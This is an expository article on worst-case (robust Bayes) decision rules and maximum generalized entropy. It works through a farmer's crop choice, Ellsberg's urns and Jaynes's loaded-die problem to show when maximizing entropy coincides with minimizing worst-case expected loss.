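# Maximum generalized entropy and worst-case decision rules for agents unsure of their model or objective

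## What worst-case rules and generalized entropy are

In decision theory, a worst-case rule (or minimax rule) is a way for an agent to choose an act when it cannot assign probabilities to all the possibilities. The agent, which may be a person, a firm, a statistical procedure or a piece of software, works out how badly each act could do under any description of the world it considers possible, then chooses the act whose worst result is least bad. The generalized entropy of a probability distribution is the loss an agent must still expect after choosing the best act for that distribution. Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, is one example.

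Abraham Wald brought minimax rules into statistics around 1950. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that anyone with only partial information about a distribution should adopt the candidate with the largest Shannon entropy. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, showed that the two procedures largely coincide for many kinds of loss, including the one behind Shannon entropy. They credit Flemming Topsøe with showing this for Shannon entropy more than twenty years earlier.

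### One decision with known probabilities

A farmer must plant one crop before knowing whether the season will be wet or dry. The crops are the acts, and wet and dry seasons are the states of the world. A loss is a number that measures how bad an act is in a given state, here in tenths of a full harvest lost.

| Crop | Wet season | Dry season |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 0 | 10 |
| Millet | 8 | 2 |
| Beans | 4 | 4 |

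(Economists usually work with utility, which is loss with the sign reversed.)

Suppose the farmer trusts a forecast that the season will be dry with probability *p*. The expected loss of a crop is the average of its two losses, weighted by their probabilities. This is 10*p* for maize, 8 − 6*p* for millet, and 4 for beans. In general, for a distribution P over states *x* and an act *a*, the expected loss is L(P, *a*) = Σ P(*x*) L(*x*, *a*). An act with the smallest expected loss under P is a Bayes act against P. The Bayes act is maize at *p* = 0.2, with an expected loss of 2, and millet at *p* = 0.8, with an expected loss of 3.2.

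A farmer with a trustworthy *p* needs nothing more. The difficulty begins when there isn't one.

### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved "risk" for cases where people can find the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar instances, by calculation or from past statistics, as insurers do. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity. Knight conceded that a person facing a single case tends to turn an opinion into a probability anyway, and then feels about it as about any other probability. This raised the question of whether the distinction affects what people do.

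Four decades later, Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* described a way to test whether people's choices reflect probabilities. Urn I contains 100 balls, red and black in an unknown ratio. Urn II contains exactly 50 of each. A correct bet on the colour of one ball wins $100. Most people who answered Ellsberg (informally, "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions") did not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they preferred Urn II to Urn I for a bet on either colour. If these choices reflected probabilities, red and black in Urn I would each have a probability below one half, which is impossible because they must sum to one. These people were therefore not acting on any single distribution for Urn I. Ellsberg thought many of them reasonable, and noted that they kept their preferences on reflection. He reports that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa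 thought they might need more training in the axioms.

One fix is to represent the agent's beliefs with a set of distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) motivates this with three tennis matches. A bettor knows that the players in the first match are evenly matched, knows nothing about the players in the second, and knows only that one player in the third is far better, but not which one. A single probability that a given player wins would be 0.5 in every match, which would hide a difference that seems to matter for betting. A set can show the difference by containing only 0.5 for the first match, every value from 0 to 1 for the second, and values near 0 or near 1 for the third.

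Such a set is the agent's model set, written Γ, and each distribution in it is a model. The agent puts no weights on the models, so it cannot average them into one distribution and treat the problem as ordinary risk. Suppose the farmer has several climate models, which put the chance of a dry season anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5. Equal weights across that range would give *p* = 0.35, and maize would have the lower expected loss, 3.5 against 4 for beans, but the farmer has no weights with which to do this calculation.

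Model sets arise in at least two ways, which the economists Hansen and Sargent (2023) distinguish in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*. An agent may have a family of definite theories but distrust every proposal for weighting them. Or it may have one model that it believes is only roughly right, in which case the natural set contains all distributions statistically close to that model. The agent in *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making* (2025) is of the second type. It considers a set of alternatives around its trained model and picks the policy that minimizes the worst-case cost, called free energy, over that set.

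### The robust Bayes act

Faced with a model set, the agent can score each act by its largest expected loss over Γ and choose the act with the smallest score:

minimize over *a* the maximum over P in Γ of L(P, *a*).

An act that solves this problem is called a robust Bayes act, or Γ-minimax act. Stated in utilities, the same rule is maxmin expected utility, under which the agent chooses the act whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest. This rule reproduces the choices in Ellsberg's experiment because the chance of winning a bet on either colour from Urn I could be as low as zero, while a bet on Urn II wins half the time.

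For the farmer whose models run from 0.2 to 0.5, the worst expected losses are 5 for maize (at *p* = 0.5), 6.8 for millet (at *p* = 0.2) and 4 for beans, so beans are the robust choice. If better measurements narrow the range to between 0.2 and 0.3, the worst expected loss for maize falls to 3, and the same rule selects maize. The rule's caution therefore comes from the width of the model set, not from a built-in preference for the safe crop, and justifying that caution requires justifying the set.

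### Generalized entropy

The generalized entropy of a distribution is the expected loss of its Bayes act:

H(P) = minimum over *a* of L(P, *a*).

(When no act attains the minimum, the definition uses the greatest lower bound instead.) The farmer's table gives these values:

| Chance of a dry season | Maize | Millet | Beans | H(P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 2 |
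| 0.4 | 4 | 5.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 3.2 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

H is small when some crop suits the likely weather and largest at intermediate probabilities, where the farmer can do no better than beans. In this sense, H measures how hard it is to act under a distribution. It reflects more than ignorance. A farmer who is certain of drought still has H = 2, because even the best crop loses two tenths in a dry season.

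H is also concave, meaning that the entropy of a mixture of two models is at least the average of their entropies. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the climate has *p* = 0.1 or *p* = 0.9. A farmer who hears the result plants maize or millet accordingly and expects to lose 1 or 2.6, which averages to 1.8. A farmer who doesn't hear it faces *p* = 0.5 and expects to lose 4. Losing information can never reduce the best achievable expected loss. Geometrically, the expected loss of each crop is a straight line in *p*, and H is the lowest of these lines at each *p*, so it can bend only downwards.

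The entropy H(P) depends on the loss, and Grünwald and Dawid list several cases. If the act is a guess at the state, and the loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, H(P) is one minus the probability of the most likely state. If the act is a number and the loss is the squared error, the Bayes act is the mean and H(P) is the variance. If the act is a forecast, a distribution Q over the states, with loss −log Q(*x*) when *x* occurs, the best forecast under P is P itself, and its expected loss is −Σ P(*x*) log P(*x*), the Shannon entropy.

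H is also the baseline for regret. The regret of an act under P is L(P, *a*) − H(P), its expected loss minus that of the best act for P. An agent can minimize its largest regret over Γ instead of its largest loss, and this may lead to a different act. With models from 0.2 to 0.5, beans have a regret of 2 if the truth is 0.2, since maize would have lost only 2. Maize never has a regret above 1. A farmer who must choose a single crop would therefore plant maize under the regret rule, rather than beans as under the robust Bayes rule.

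Under logarithmic loss, regret is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(*x*) log (P(*x*)/Q(*x*)). It is the expected log ratio of the two distributions and measures how far Q is from P. Suppose a coin is fair, but a forecaster always announces a 90% chance of heads. With logarithms to base 2, the forecaster's expected loss is about 1.74 bits a toss. One bit is the entropy of the coin, which nobody could avoid, and the other 0.74 is the divergence. If the coin instead lands heads 90% of the time and the forecast is 50%, the divergence is 0.53 bits. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense, since it depends on the order of the distributions. It is zero only when the distributions agree, and infinite when Q gives no probability to something that can happen under P.

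This split of loss into entropy plus divergence is quite general. *Bayesimax Theory* (Vangala, 2025) describes it for any scoring rule under which honest forecasts are uniquely best. *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) extends it to density matrices, which describe quantum states and which some machine-learning researchers now use to measure the diversity of a dataset.

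### The agent against Nature

Decision theorists often treat the worst case as a game between the agent and an imagined opponent, Nature. The agent picks an act to make its expected loss small, while Nature picks a model from Γ to make that loss as large as possible. The game is only a way to organize two calculations. The first finds the smallest worst-case expected loss the agent can guarantee by its choice of act. The second takes the lowest expected loss the agent could achieve under each model P, which is H(P), and finds the largest such value in Γ.

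A saddle point is a pair, a model P\* and an act *a*\*, from which neither player gains by deviating alone:

L(P, *a*\*) ≤ L(P\*, *a*\*) ≤ L(P\*, *a*), for every model P in Γ and every act *a*.

With models from 0.2 to 0.5, the pair "*p* = 0.5, beans" is a saddle point, because no other model in the range raises the expected loss from beans, and no crop beats beans at *p* = 0.5. The pair "*p* = 0.4, maize" is not a saddle point. Maize ties with beans as a Bayes act there, but changing *p* to 0.5 raises the expected loss from maize from 4 to 5. Whenever a saddle point exists, its model has maximum entropy and its act is robust Bayes. However, as the maize example shows, not every Bayes act against that model is robust Bayes.

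Some games have a saddle point only if the agent may randomize. Suppose the agent guesses which side of a coin of unknown bias will land up, and loses 1 if the guess is wrong. Always guessing heads or always guessing tails has a worst-case expected loss of 1. If the agent instead chooses its guess by tossing a separate, fair coin, its expected loss is one half, whatever the bias of the first coin. The maximum-entropy model is that the first coin is unbiased. Grünwald and Dawid point out that every guess, and every way of randomizing between guesses, is a Bayes act against this model, but only randomizing evenly is robust.

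The coin toss helps only if Nature must commit to a model without seeing how the coin landed. If the agent imagines the worst case after each toss, the expected loss goes back to 1. Ellsberg noticed the same thing about the urns. Subjects free to choose their colour could toss a coin for it, and that might change which urn they preferred. A fair toss makes a bet on Urn I win half the time whatever the urn contains, provided the person thinks of the contents as settled before the toss.

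Mixtures matter on Nature's side too. In the lopsided tennis match, one player's chance of winning is either 0.1 or 0.9, and the agent has to guess the winner. Each model alone has an entropy of only 0.1, but an agent that doesn't know which model holds cannot bring its worst expected loss below 0.5. Adding the mixtures of the two models to the set raises the maximum entropy to 0.5, the entropy of the even mixture, so that it equals the agent's lowest possible worst-case loss. The added mixtures don't increase that loss, because the expected loss of any act under a mixture lies between its expected losses under the models being mixed. Theorists therefore usually take Γ to be convex, meaning that it includes all mixtures of its members.

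### When the objective is the uncertain part

So far the agent has known what counts as a loss and been unsure only about the world, but it may also be unsure about the objective. If the farmer's table listed "the landowner wants grain" and "the landowner wants fodder" instead of "wet season" and "dry season", a tenant who must plant without asking would face the same problem with the same arithmetic. An agent unsure of both the world and the objective can use a set of pairs, each with a probability distribution and a loss function. In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, Eysenbach and Levine's *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* likewise treats disturbances to the environment's behaviour and the reward function within one robust framework.

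The translation needs one extra assumption: losses under different objectives must share a scale, because the worst case compares them. Suppose the fodder column is in different units and every number in it should be doubled. The robust choice over the full range of possibilities then changes from beans to an even randomization between beans and millet. Uncertainty about the weather doesn't raise this problem, because both columns measure the harvest on the same scale.

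In 1952 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a test for all such rules, which is quoted as an epigraph to *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (2020). Good held that a minimax solution is reasonable if and only if the least favourable prior is reasonable given what the agent believes. The least favourable prior is the distribution under which the agent's expected loss is highest even when the agent knows the distribution and chooses the best act for it, so it is the distribution with maximum generalized entropy. For the farmer, this prior puts the chance of drought at 40 to 50%, and a farmer who finds that figure absurd should not plant beans because of it. Two questions remain about the robust Bayes rule. One is whether its caution is justified because it guards against models that deserve to be taken seriously, and the other is how much the agent gives up for that caution when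 the true conditions are more favourable.

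## Predicting a die when only its average is known

At a Brandeis summer school in 1962, Jaynes posed a problem about a loaded die. After very many throws, the average is 4.5 spots, not the 3.5 expected of a fair die. What probability should each face have on the next throw?

Many different dice have an average of 4.5. One might show 4 on half its throws and 5 on the other half, while another shows 6 on 70% of throws and 1 on the rest. The model set Γ contains every distribution over the six faces with this mean, and the chance of a six in these distributions ranges from 0 to 0.7.

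### The forecast with the most entropy

Jaynes's answer was the distribution in Γ with the largest Shannon entropy. Finding it means maximizing −Σ P(*x*) ln P(*x*) under two constraints: the probabilities sum to 1, and Σ *x* P(*x*) = 4.5. With a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint (μ for the sum, λ for the mean), setting the derivative with respect to each P(*x*) to zero gives

−ln P(*x*) − 1 − μ − λ*x* = 0.

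The logarithm of the probability is therefore a straight line in *x*, which means that

P\*(*x*) = e^(−λ*x*) / Z, where Z = Σ e^(−λ*x*).

The mean of 4.5 then fixes λ at about −0.371, so each face is about 1.449 times as likely as the face one spot lower. *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014) lists the resulting probabilities. The last row of the table below adds the logarithmic loss for each face.

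| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P\*(*x*) | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| −ln P\*(*x*) | 2.912 | 2.541 | 2.170 | 1.799 | 1.428 | 1.057 |

The entropy of P\* is about 1.614 nats, compared with ln 6, or about 1.792 nats, for a fair die. A nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

### What logarithmic loss measures

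Logarithmic loss has a practical meaning in at least two settings, one of which is data compression. Suppose someone transmits the results of the throws using a binary code in which no codeword is the beginning of another. One such code uses two digits each for 4, 5 and 6, three digits for 3, and four digits each for 1 and 2. A codeword of *k* digits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−*k*), so choosing this code amounts to forecasting a probability of 1/4 for each of the three highest numbers, 1/8 for a 3, and 1/16 for each of the two lowest. The average number of digits per throw is the expected logarithmic loss of that forecast, in bits.

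The other setting is Kelly gambling, which is repeated betting with reinvestment. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald 2013, first presented in 2000) uses it to interpret maximum entropy. Suppose a ticket on any face costs 1 unit and pays 6 if that face comes up. In every round the gambler bets all the capital, putting a fraction Q(*x*) on each face *x*. If *x* comes up, the capital is multiplied by 6Q(*x*). The logarithm of the capital therefore grows on average by ln 6 minus the expected logarithmic loss of Q per round.

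A gambler who wants to maximize expected capital after a single round would bet everything on the most likely face. Repeating this bet over many rounds would almost certainly ruin the gambler, because the first throw to show any other face would lose everything. By the law of large numbers, the strategy with the lower expected logarithmic loss ends up with exponentially more capital, with probability one.

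### Why this forecast is the robust Bayes act

The proof that P\* has the smallest worst-case expected loss takes three steps.

1. *P\* has the same expected loss under every model in Γ.* Its loss on face *x* is about 3.283 − 0.371*x*, a straight line, so its expected loss depends only on the mean. Under any distribution with mean 4.5 this is 3.283 − 0.371 × 4.5 = 1.614. The die that shows only 4s and 5s gives (1.799 + 1.428)/2 = 1.614, and the die that shows only 1s and 6s gives 0.3 × 2.912 + 0.7 × 1.057 = 1.614. Decision theorists call an act with this property an equalizer.
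2. *Every other forecast has a worse worst case.* If the true model is P\*, any other forecast Q loses more than 1.614, because its regret, the KL divergence from P\* to Q, is positive. Since P\* belongs to Γ, the worst case for Q is at least this bad.
3. *No model in Γ has more entropy than P\*.* The entropy of a model cannot exceed the expected loss of any particular forecast under it, and P\* loses only 1.614. (Setting the derivatives to zero did not establish this, since it finds only a stationary point.)

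Using P\* as both Nature's model and the agent's forecast therefore gives a saddle point. Grünwald and Dawid give this proof for any constraint on mean values, under mild conditions, and say that Grünwald noticed how short it is in his 1998 doctoral thesis. They also point out that the agent was free to choose a forecast outside Γ.

The gambler's guarantee follows from the first step. At odds that would be fair for an honest die, a gambler who knows only the mean can bet according to P\* and multiply capital by about e^(1.792 − 1.614) = 1.195 per round in the long run, for any die in Γ.

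A uniform forecast, which makes no use of the mean, loses ln 6 = 1.792 on every throw, so a gambler who follows it never gains or loses anything. It is also an equalizer, but the second step fails because the uniform distribution has a mean of 3.5 and lies outside Γ. A forecast that gives 4 and 5 a probability of one half each is in Γ, but its worst-case loss is infinite because other dice in Γ sometimes show a 6, and a gambler who followed it would lose everything the first time that happened.

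### What the game adds to Jaynes's argument

The general result is older than the short proof. Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, described a game in which an observer chooses a code and nature chooses a distribution consistent with how a physical system was prepared. The observer's loss is the average code length. Topsøe proved that for any convex set of distributions over a countable set of states, if the entropies in the set have a finite upper limit, that limit is the value of the game, and exactly one code guarantees an average length no greater than it. This holds even if no distribution in the set reaches the limit.

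Topsøe's later paper, *A Quantitative Theory of Cognition with Applications* (2014), reports that Pfaffelhuber had reached the game-theoretic view independently and that later authors often overlooked both papers. Topsøe had hoped to discuss the idea with Jaynes at a 1993 conference in Paris, but Jaynes was too ill to attend.

Jaynes argued in 1957 for the maximum-entropy distribution because it is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information", and any other choice would assume information the forecaster does not have (quoted in Williamson 2023, *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*). This argument persuades only people who already accept Shannon entropy as the measure of commitment. The game replaces that premise with a guarantee, in binary digits or money, that anyone can check.

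The guarantee rests on the premises that the forecaster cares about the worst case and that logarithmic loss is the right loss. Grünwald and Dawid decline to argue for the first, noting that minimax rules have their own problems. The second matters because a different loss function generally leads to a different distribution. Williamson defends logarithmic loss as the default for someone who doesn't yet know what decisions the forecast will serve, and derives it from five conditions. One is that losses on independent questions should add, which logarithmic loss satisfies because probabilities of independent events multiply and the logarithm turns products into sums. This is a reasonable case for using logarithmic loss in a general-purpose forecast, but a forecaster who knows the actual stakes doesn't need a default.

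### The choice of basic outcomes

Maximum entropy can give different answers to the same question when people describe the outcomes differently. In Grünwald's example, Mr. X distinguishes three outcomes, 1, 2 and 3, and has no other information. The maximum-entropy distribution gives each a probability of 1/3. Mrs. Y can tell only whether the outcome is 1 or not, so she gives each of her two outcomes a probability of 1/2. They disagree about the probability of outcome 1, although neither has more information than the other about how likely it is.

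In gambling terms, X and Y have different safest bets because X faces equal odds on three tickets and Y faces equal odds on two. If the odds offered to Y reflected the fact that "not 1" covers two outcomes, her safest bet would put 1/3 on outcome 1, as X's does. Grünwald shows that once the odds are fixed, redescribing the outcomes no longer changes the answer, so the choice of odds needs a justification. For a die, the symmetry of the cube is a good reason to treat the six faces alike, although van Enk mentions an objection by the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld that even here the answer changes if the description also includes which side faces are visible after the throw.

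In other problems no such symmetry exists. Bertrand's chord problem asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer may be 1/4, 1/3 or 1/2, depending on how one describes picking a chord. *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Shackel and Rowbottom, 2019) concludes that maximum entropy handles this problem no better than the older rule of giving equal probabilities to cases one has no reason to distinguish. Williamson responds to the general difficulty by taking the basic outcomes from the forecaster's language, arguing that languages evolve to describe the world efficiently and so carry some evidence about it. That may be true of ordinary vocabulary, but it helps little with newly invented categories.

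Grünwald responds by grading the uses of a maximum-entropy distribution according to how the forecaster thinks the outcomes might be weighted.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The estimate equals the true value under every model in Γ | The average payoff of a bet that pays 1 unit per spot |
| Calibrated | The estimate may be wrong given everything observed, but is right on average given some coarser summary | A 30% forecast of rain, when it rains on 30% of the days that receive this forecast |
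| Well-defined | All the candidate weightings give the same estimate, but it may be wrong | The probability of a six, 0.347, if symmetry settles the weighting |
| Ill-defined | The estimate changes with the weighting | The probability of outcome 1 for X and Y |

The expected logarithmic loss of P\* on the die is also in the top grade. A forecaster who uses P\* knows how well it will do on average, even if P\* is the wrong distribution. But a casino that priced bets on a six at 0.347 would be relying on a guess, because the true chance could be twice that, or zero. When there is no natural weighting, Grünwald suggests weighting the possible values of the quantity whose average is known equally. This gives stable estimates of anything that depends only on that quantity. For anything else, he advises against maximum entropy.

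### When the model set has a gap

The proof for the die relied on Γ being defined by a mean, which makes it convex. Grünwald also considers an event whose probability is either 0.1 or 0.95, so Γ is not convex. The entropies of these two models are about 0.33 and 0.20 nats, so maximizing entropy selects 0.1. If the true probability is 0.95, however, that forecast has an expected loss of about 2.19. A forecast of 0.5 minimizes the worst-case loss and has an expected loss of about 0.69 under either model.

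Here the two procedures disagree, and the maximum-entropy answer is clearly the more dangerous one. Adding the mixtures of the two models to Γ makes the procedures agree again, as in the lopsided tennis match. Williamson makes this remedy a general rule. If the evidence shows that a chance is either *x* or *y*, any degree of belief between them is admissible. So when maximum entropy and worst-case loss disagree, the reason for choosing one answer over the other comes from the worst-case calculation.

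### From past throws to a constraint

In Jaynes's problem, we know the average of past throws, but the proof requires the mean of the probability distribution for the next throw. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, examines the rule that sets this mean equal to the reported average, and finds Jaynes's argument for it unsatisfactory. A Bayesian would instead start from a prior over the unknown chances of the six faces and condition on the reported average. Van Enk does this with a flat prior, for a very long series of throws.

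| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, average 4.5 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| Bayesian updating, average 4.5 | 0.062 | 0.078 | 0.103 | 0.153 | 0.262 | 0.342 |
| Maximum entropy, average 3.5 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Bayesian updating, average 3.5 | 0.141 | 0.166 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.166 | 0.141 |

The maximum-entropy and Bayesian forecasts differ only slightly at an average of 4.5, but no choice of prior can remove the differences altogether. Before hearing the average, a forecaster who treats the faces alike gives "1 or 6" the same probability as "3 or 4". A Bayesian's probability for each pair must also equal the expected value of the probability they will give it after hearing the average. Maximum entropy breaks this rule. At an average of 4.5, it gives "1 or 6" a probability of 0.40 and "3 or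 4" only 0.28. If each face is *r* times as likely as the one below, the first probability exceeds the second by *r*(*r*² − 1)(*r*³ − 1)/Z, which is positive unless *r* = 1. The forecaster could therefore satisfy the rule only by being certain beforehand that the average would be 3.5. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony published an objection of this kind in 1971. It doesn't apply to the Bayesian forecasts, because they give "3 or 4" the higher probability when the average is near 3.5.

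Seidenfeld later showed that the two methods agree only in special circumstances, such as when the evidence just rules out some outcomes. If we learn that a fair die landed on an even number, both methods give 2, 4 and 6 a probability of 1/3 each. Grünwald and Dawid accept that the conflict also arises with their generalized entropies.

For an agent following the robust Bayes rule, the conflict depends mostly on where Γ comes from. The proof holds if the agent really knows that the mean is 4.5. If the agent has only a limited sample, Γ should be wider, which is why Williamson uses a confidence interval. Suppose the interval runs from 4.3 to 4.7. The robust forecast is then the maximum-entropy distribution with mean 4.3, which lowers the probability of a six to about 0.30 and raises the guaranteed loss to about 1.68 nats. The two forecasts for an average of 4.5 also differ little in loss.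 The Bayesian one does worst if the die shows 4 on three quarters of its throws and 6 on the rest, and even then it loses only about 0.06 nats per throw more than P\*.

The gap is larger for bets on several throws. A six on the first throw is evidence that the die favours sixes. Van Enk's Bayesian calculation accounts for this and gives two sixes in a row a probability of about 0.155, whereas squaring the single-throw probability gives 0.117. Jaynes conceded that the maximum-entropy solution applies only to a single throw and does not predict frequencies. New throws also leave the forecast P\* unchanged unless the agent changes Γ, even if the next thousand are all 1s and 6s that still average 4.5.

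### Stating which predictions are safe

Grünwald (2016), in *Safe Probability*, developed the earlier grades into a more general theory. The agent starts with a set of models but acts on a single "pragmatic" distribution, which may depend on the task and need not be true. The distribution is safe for a kind of prediction if those predictions are as good, on average, as they would be if the distribution were true. The strictest notion of safety requires the correct probabilities given every observation, while weaker ones require only that certain averages are correct.

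One of Grünwald's examples concerns two yes-or-no quantities. Suppose a traveller knows that 90% of trains are on time and sees that the next one is red rather than blue, but has no idea whether colour and punctuality are related. Across all the models that fit this knowledge, the probability that the train is on time, given that it is red, ranges from 0 to 1. The same is true for blue, so the traveller seems to know less after seeing either colour. Statisticians call this dilation, and it is a risk of updating whole sets of models.

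Grünwald's alternative is to ignore the colour and keep using 0.9. This is safe if the traveller's losses depend only on punctuality and the traveller's actions, because average losses will then equal what the traveller calculates. It is unsafe if a bookmaker offers bets only on red trains, because the late trains could all be red.

Grünwald would like every statistical analysis to come with a list of the inferences for which it is safe, though he concedes the theory is still too complicated for everyday use. For Jaynes's die, the list could include the average number of spots and the expected logarithmic loss, but it would have to leave out the chance of a six.

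## Choosing an act under any loss function

The proof for the die relied on two features of logarithmic loss. The best forecast for a distribution is the distribution itself, and the loss of the maximum-entropy forecast changes linearly with the number of spots. Neither is guaranteed for a farmer choosing between maize, millet and beans. Grünwald and Dawid proved that the link between entropy and worst-case loss still holds if the agent maximizes the entropy defined by its own loss function. They outlined this result in a four-page workshop paper, *Game theory, maximum generalized entropy, minimum discrepancy, robust Bayes and Pythagoras* (2002), and published the full theory two years later. They wrote that the worst-case reading of Shannon entropy and generalized entropy both existed already, and that their main contribution was to combine them.

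### The theorem and its proof

In the simplest version, there are finitely many states and the losses are bounded. The model set Γ must be convex and closed, where closed means that it contains the limit of any converging sequence of its models. The last condition concerns the acts. Each act, randomized or not, has a list of expected losses, one for each state. The set of all these lists, called the risk set, must also be closed. Under these conditions,

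maximum over P in Γ of H(P) = minimum over *a* of the maximum over P in Γ of L(P, *a*),

and there is a saddle point (P\*, *a*\*). The model P\* has maximum generalized entropy, and *a*\* is both a robust Bayes act and a Bayes act against P\*.

The theorem can save a lot of work. An agent that tackles the worst case directly has to find the worst model for every act and then compare the acts. With the theorem, it can solve a single maximization over models and then search only among the acts that are best against the resulting model.

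To see why a saddle point gives both results, write V for L(P\*, *a*\*). By definition, L(P, *a*\*) ≤ V for every model P in Γ, and V ≤ L(P\*, *a*) for every act *a*.

1. *The act a\* is a Bayes act against P\*.* No act has an expected loss below V under P\*, and *a*\* achieves V. Hence H(P\*) = V.
2. *The model P\* has maximum entropy.* For any P in Γ, H(P) is the smallest expected loss achievable under P, so it is at most L(P, *a*\*), which is at most V.
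3. *The act a\* is robust Bayes.* Its expected loss never exceeds V. Any other act loses at least V under P\*, so its worst case is no better.

These steps don't need the conditions, which are used only to show that a saddle point exists. With two states and finitely many acts, a graph can show this. Each act's expected loss is a straight line, and H is the height of the lowest line at each *p*. If H peaks inside the range of *p* and a flat line passes through the peak, that line's act is robust. If no flat line does, a rising line and a falling line cross there, and randomizing between their two acts in the right proportion produces a flat line at the height of the peak. If H instead peaks at one end of the range, an act whose line climbs towards that end has a lower expected loss everywhere else. For more states, Grünwald and Dawid use a variant of John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem.

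The saddle point also limits regret. Under a model P, the robust act has an expected loss of at most H(P\*) and the best act has an expected loss of H(P), so the regret is at most H(P\*) − H(P). For the farmer whose models run from *p* = 0.2 to *p* = 0.5, this limit is 4 − 2 = 2 at *p* = 0.2, which equals the regret of beans there. The robust act can therefore have high regret only when the best act's expected loss is much lower under the true model than under the worst one.

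### What each condition does

The lopsided tennis match showed why Γ must be convex. In that example, the two sides of the equation differ if Γ leaves out mixtures of its models.

A model set that isn't closed may have no maximum-entropy model. Suppose the farmer knows only that the chance of drought, *p*, is below 0.3. H is then 10*p*, which approaches 3 but never reaches it. This failure is harmless, because maize is still the robust act and is a Bayes act against the limiting model, *p* = 0.3.

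If the risk set isn't closed, there may be no best act. Suppose a mechanic can test a part for any positive whole number of hours *n*, with a loss of 1/*n* in every state. A longer test is always better, so there is no robust Bayes act. Both sides of the equation still equal zero if we use greatest lower bounds instead of minimums. With finitely many acts, the risk set is always closed.

Expected losses are always finite if the loss function is bounded. Logarithmic loss is not bounded, since it can be infinite. Grünwald and Dawid prove further theorems that cover such losses and also allow infinitely many states. Several of these theorems require Γ to be "tight", which means that no sequence of distributions in Γ can move a fixed amount of probability to ever more remote states.

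### One die, four losses

The entropy that an agent should maximize depends on what it has to do.

| Loss function | The agent chooses | Loss when *x* occurs | Bayes act | H(P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | A forecast Q | −log Q(*x*) | P itself | −Σ P(*x*) log P(*x*), the Shannon entropy |
| Brier score | A forecast Q | (1 − Q(*x*))² plus Q(*y*)² for every other state *y* | P itself | 1 − Σ P(*x*)² |
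| Zero-one | A guess at the state | 0 if right, 1 if wrong | The most likely state | 1 − the largest P(*x*) |
| Squared error | A number *a* | (*x* − *a*)² | The mean | The variance |

The following table shows how much the choice of loss changes the maximum-entropy model for Jaynes's die, which has a mean of 4.5. The first row comes from the previous section, and the others come from applying Grünwald and Dawid's method to the same model set.

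| Loss function | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Largest H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 1.614 |
| Brier score | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 | 0.776 |
| Zero-one | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Squared error | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 5.25 |

Under the Brier score, the loss of a forecast Q on face *x* is 1 − 2Q(*x*) + Σ Q(*y*)², summed over all six faces. If the probabilities lie on a straight line, so do the losses, and every die with the same mean then gives the same expected loss. The logarithmic solution makes each face 1.449 times as likely as the one below, while the Brier solution adds 0.057 to the probability of the one below. The straight line works for means up to about 4.67. Beyond that, it would give face 1 a negative probability, so the solution sets that probability to zero, and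 the forecast no longer has the same expected loss under every model.

For squared error, the agent should name 4.5, because every model in Γ has that mean. Maximizing the entropy only determines the largest possible expected squared error, which is 5.25 and occurs when the die shows only 1s and 6s.

The probability of a six ranges from 0.25 to 0.7 across these rows, although the evidence about the die is the same. Each maximum-entropy model is the die under which an agent with that loss would do worst even if it knew the probabilities, so it is not an estimate of the actual die. Using a model under a different loss can be disastrous. For example, a forecaster who announced the squared-error model under logarithmic loss would have an infinite loss the first time the die showed a 2.

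### Why not just any best act?

Under zero-one loss, maximizing the entropy and then choosing any best act against the result can fail to protect an agent in the worst case, as with the coin of unknown bias, so the theorem does not justify that procedure. The maximum-entropy distribution for guessing the die gives 3, 4, 5 and 6 a probability of 1/4 each, so any guess from 3 to 6 is a Bayes act against it. But an agent who always guesses 6 is never right if the die shows only 4s and 5s. Choosing among the four faces at random with equal probability is also a Bayes act, and it is right only 16% of the time if the die shows 2 on three eighths of its throws and 6 on the rest.

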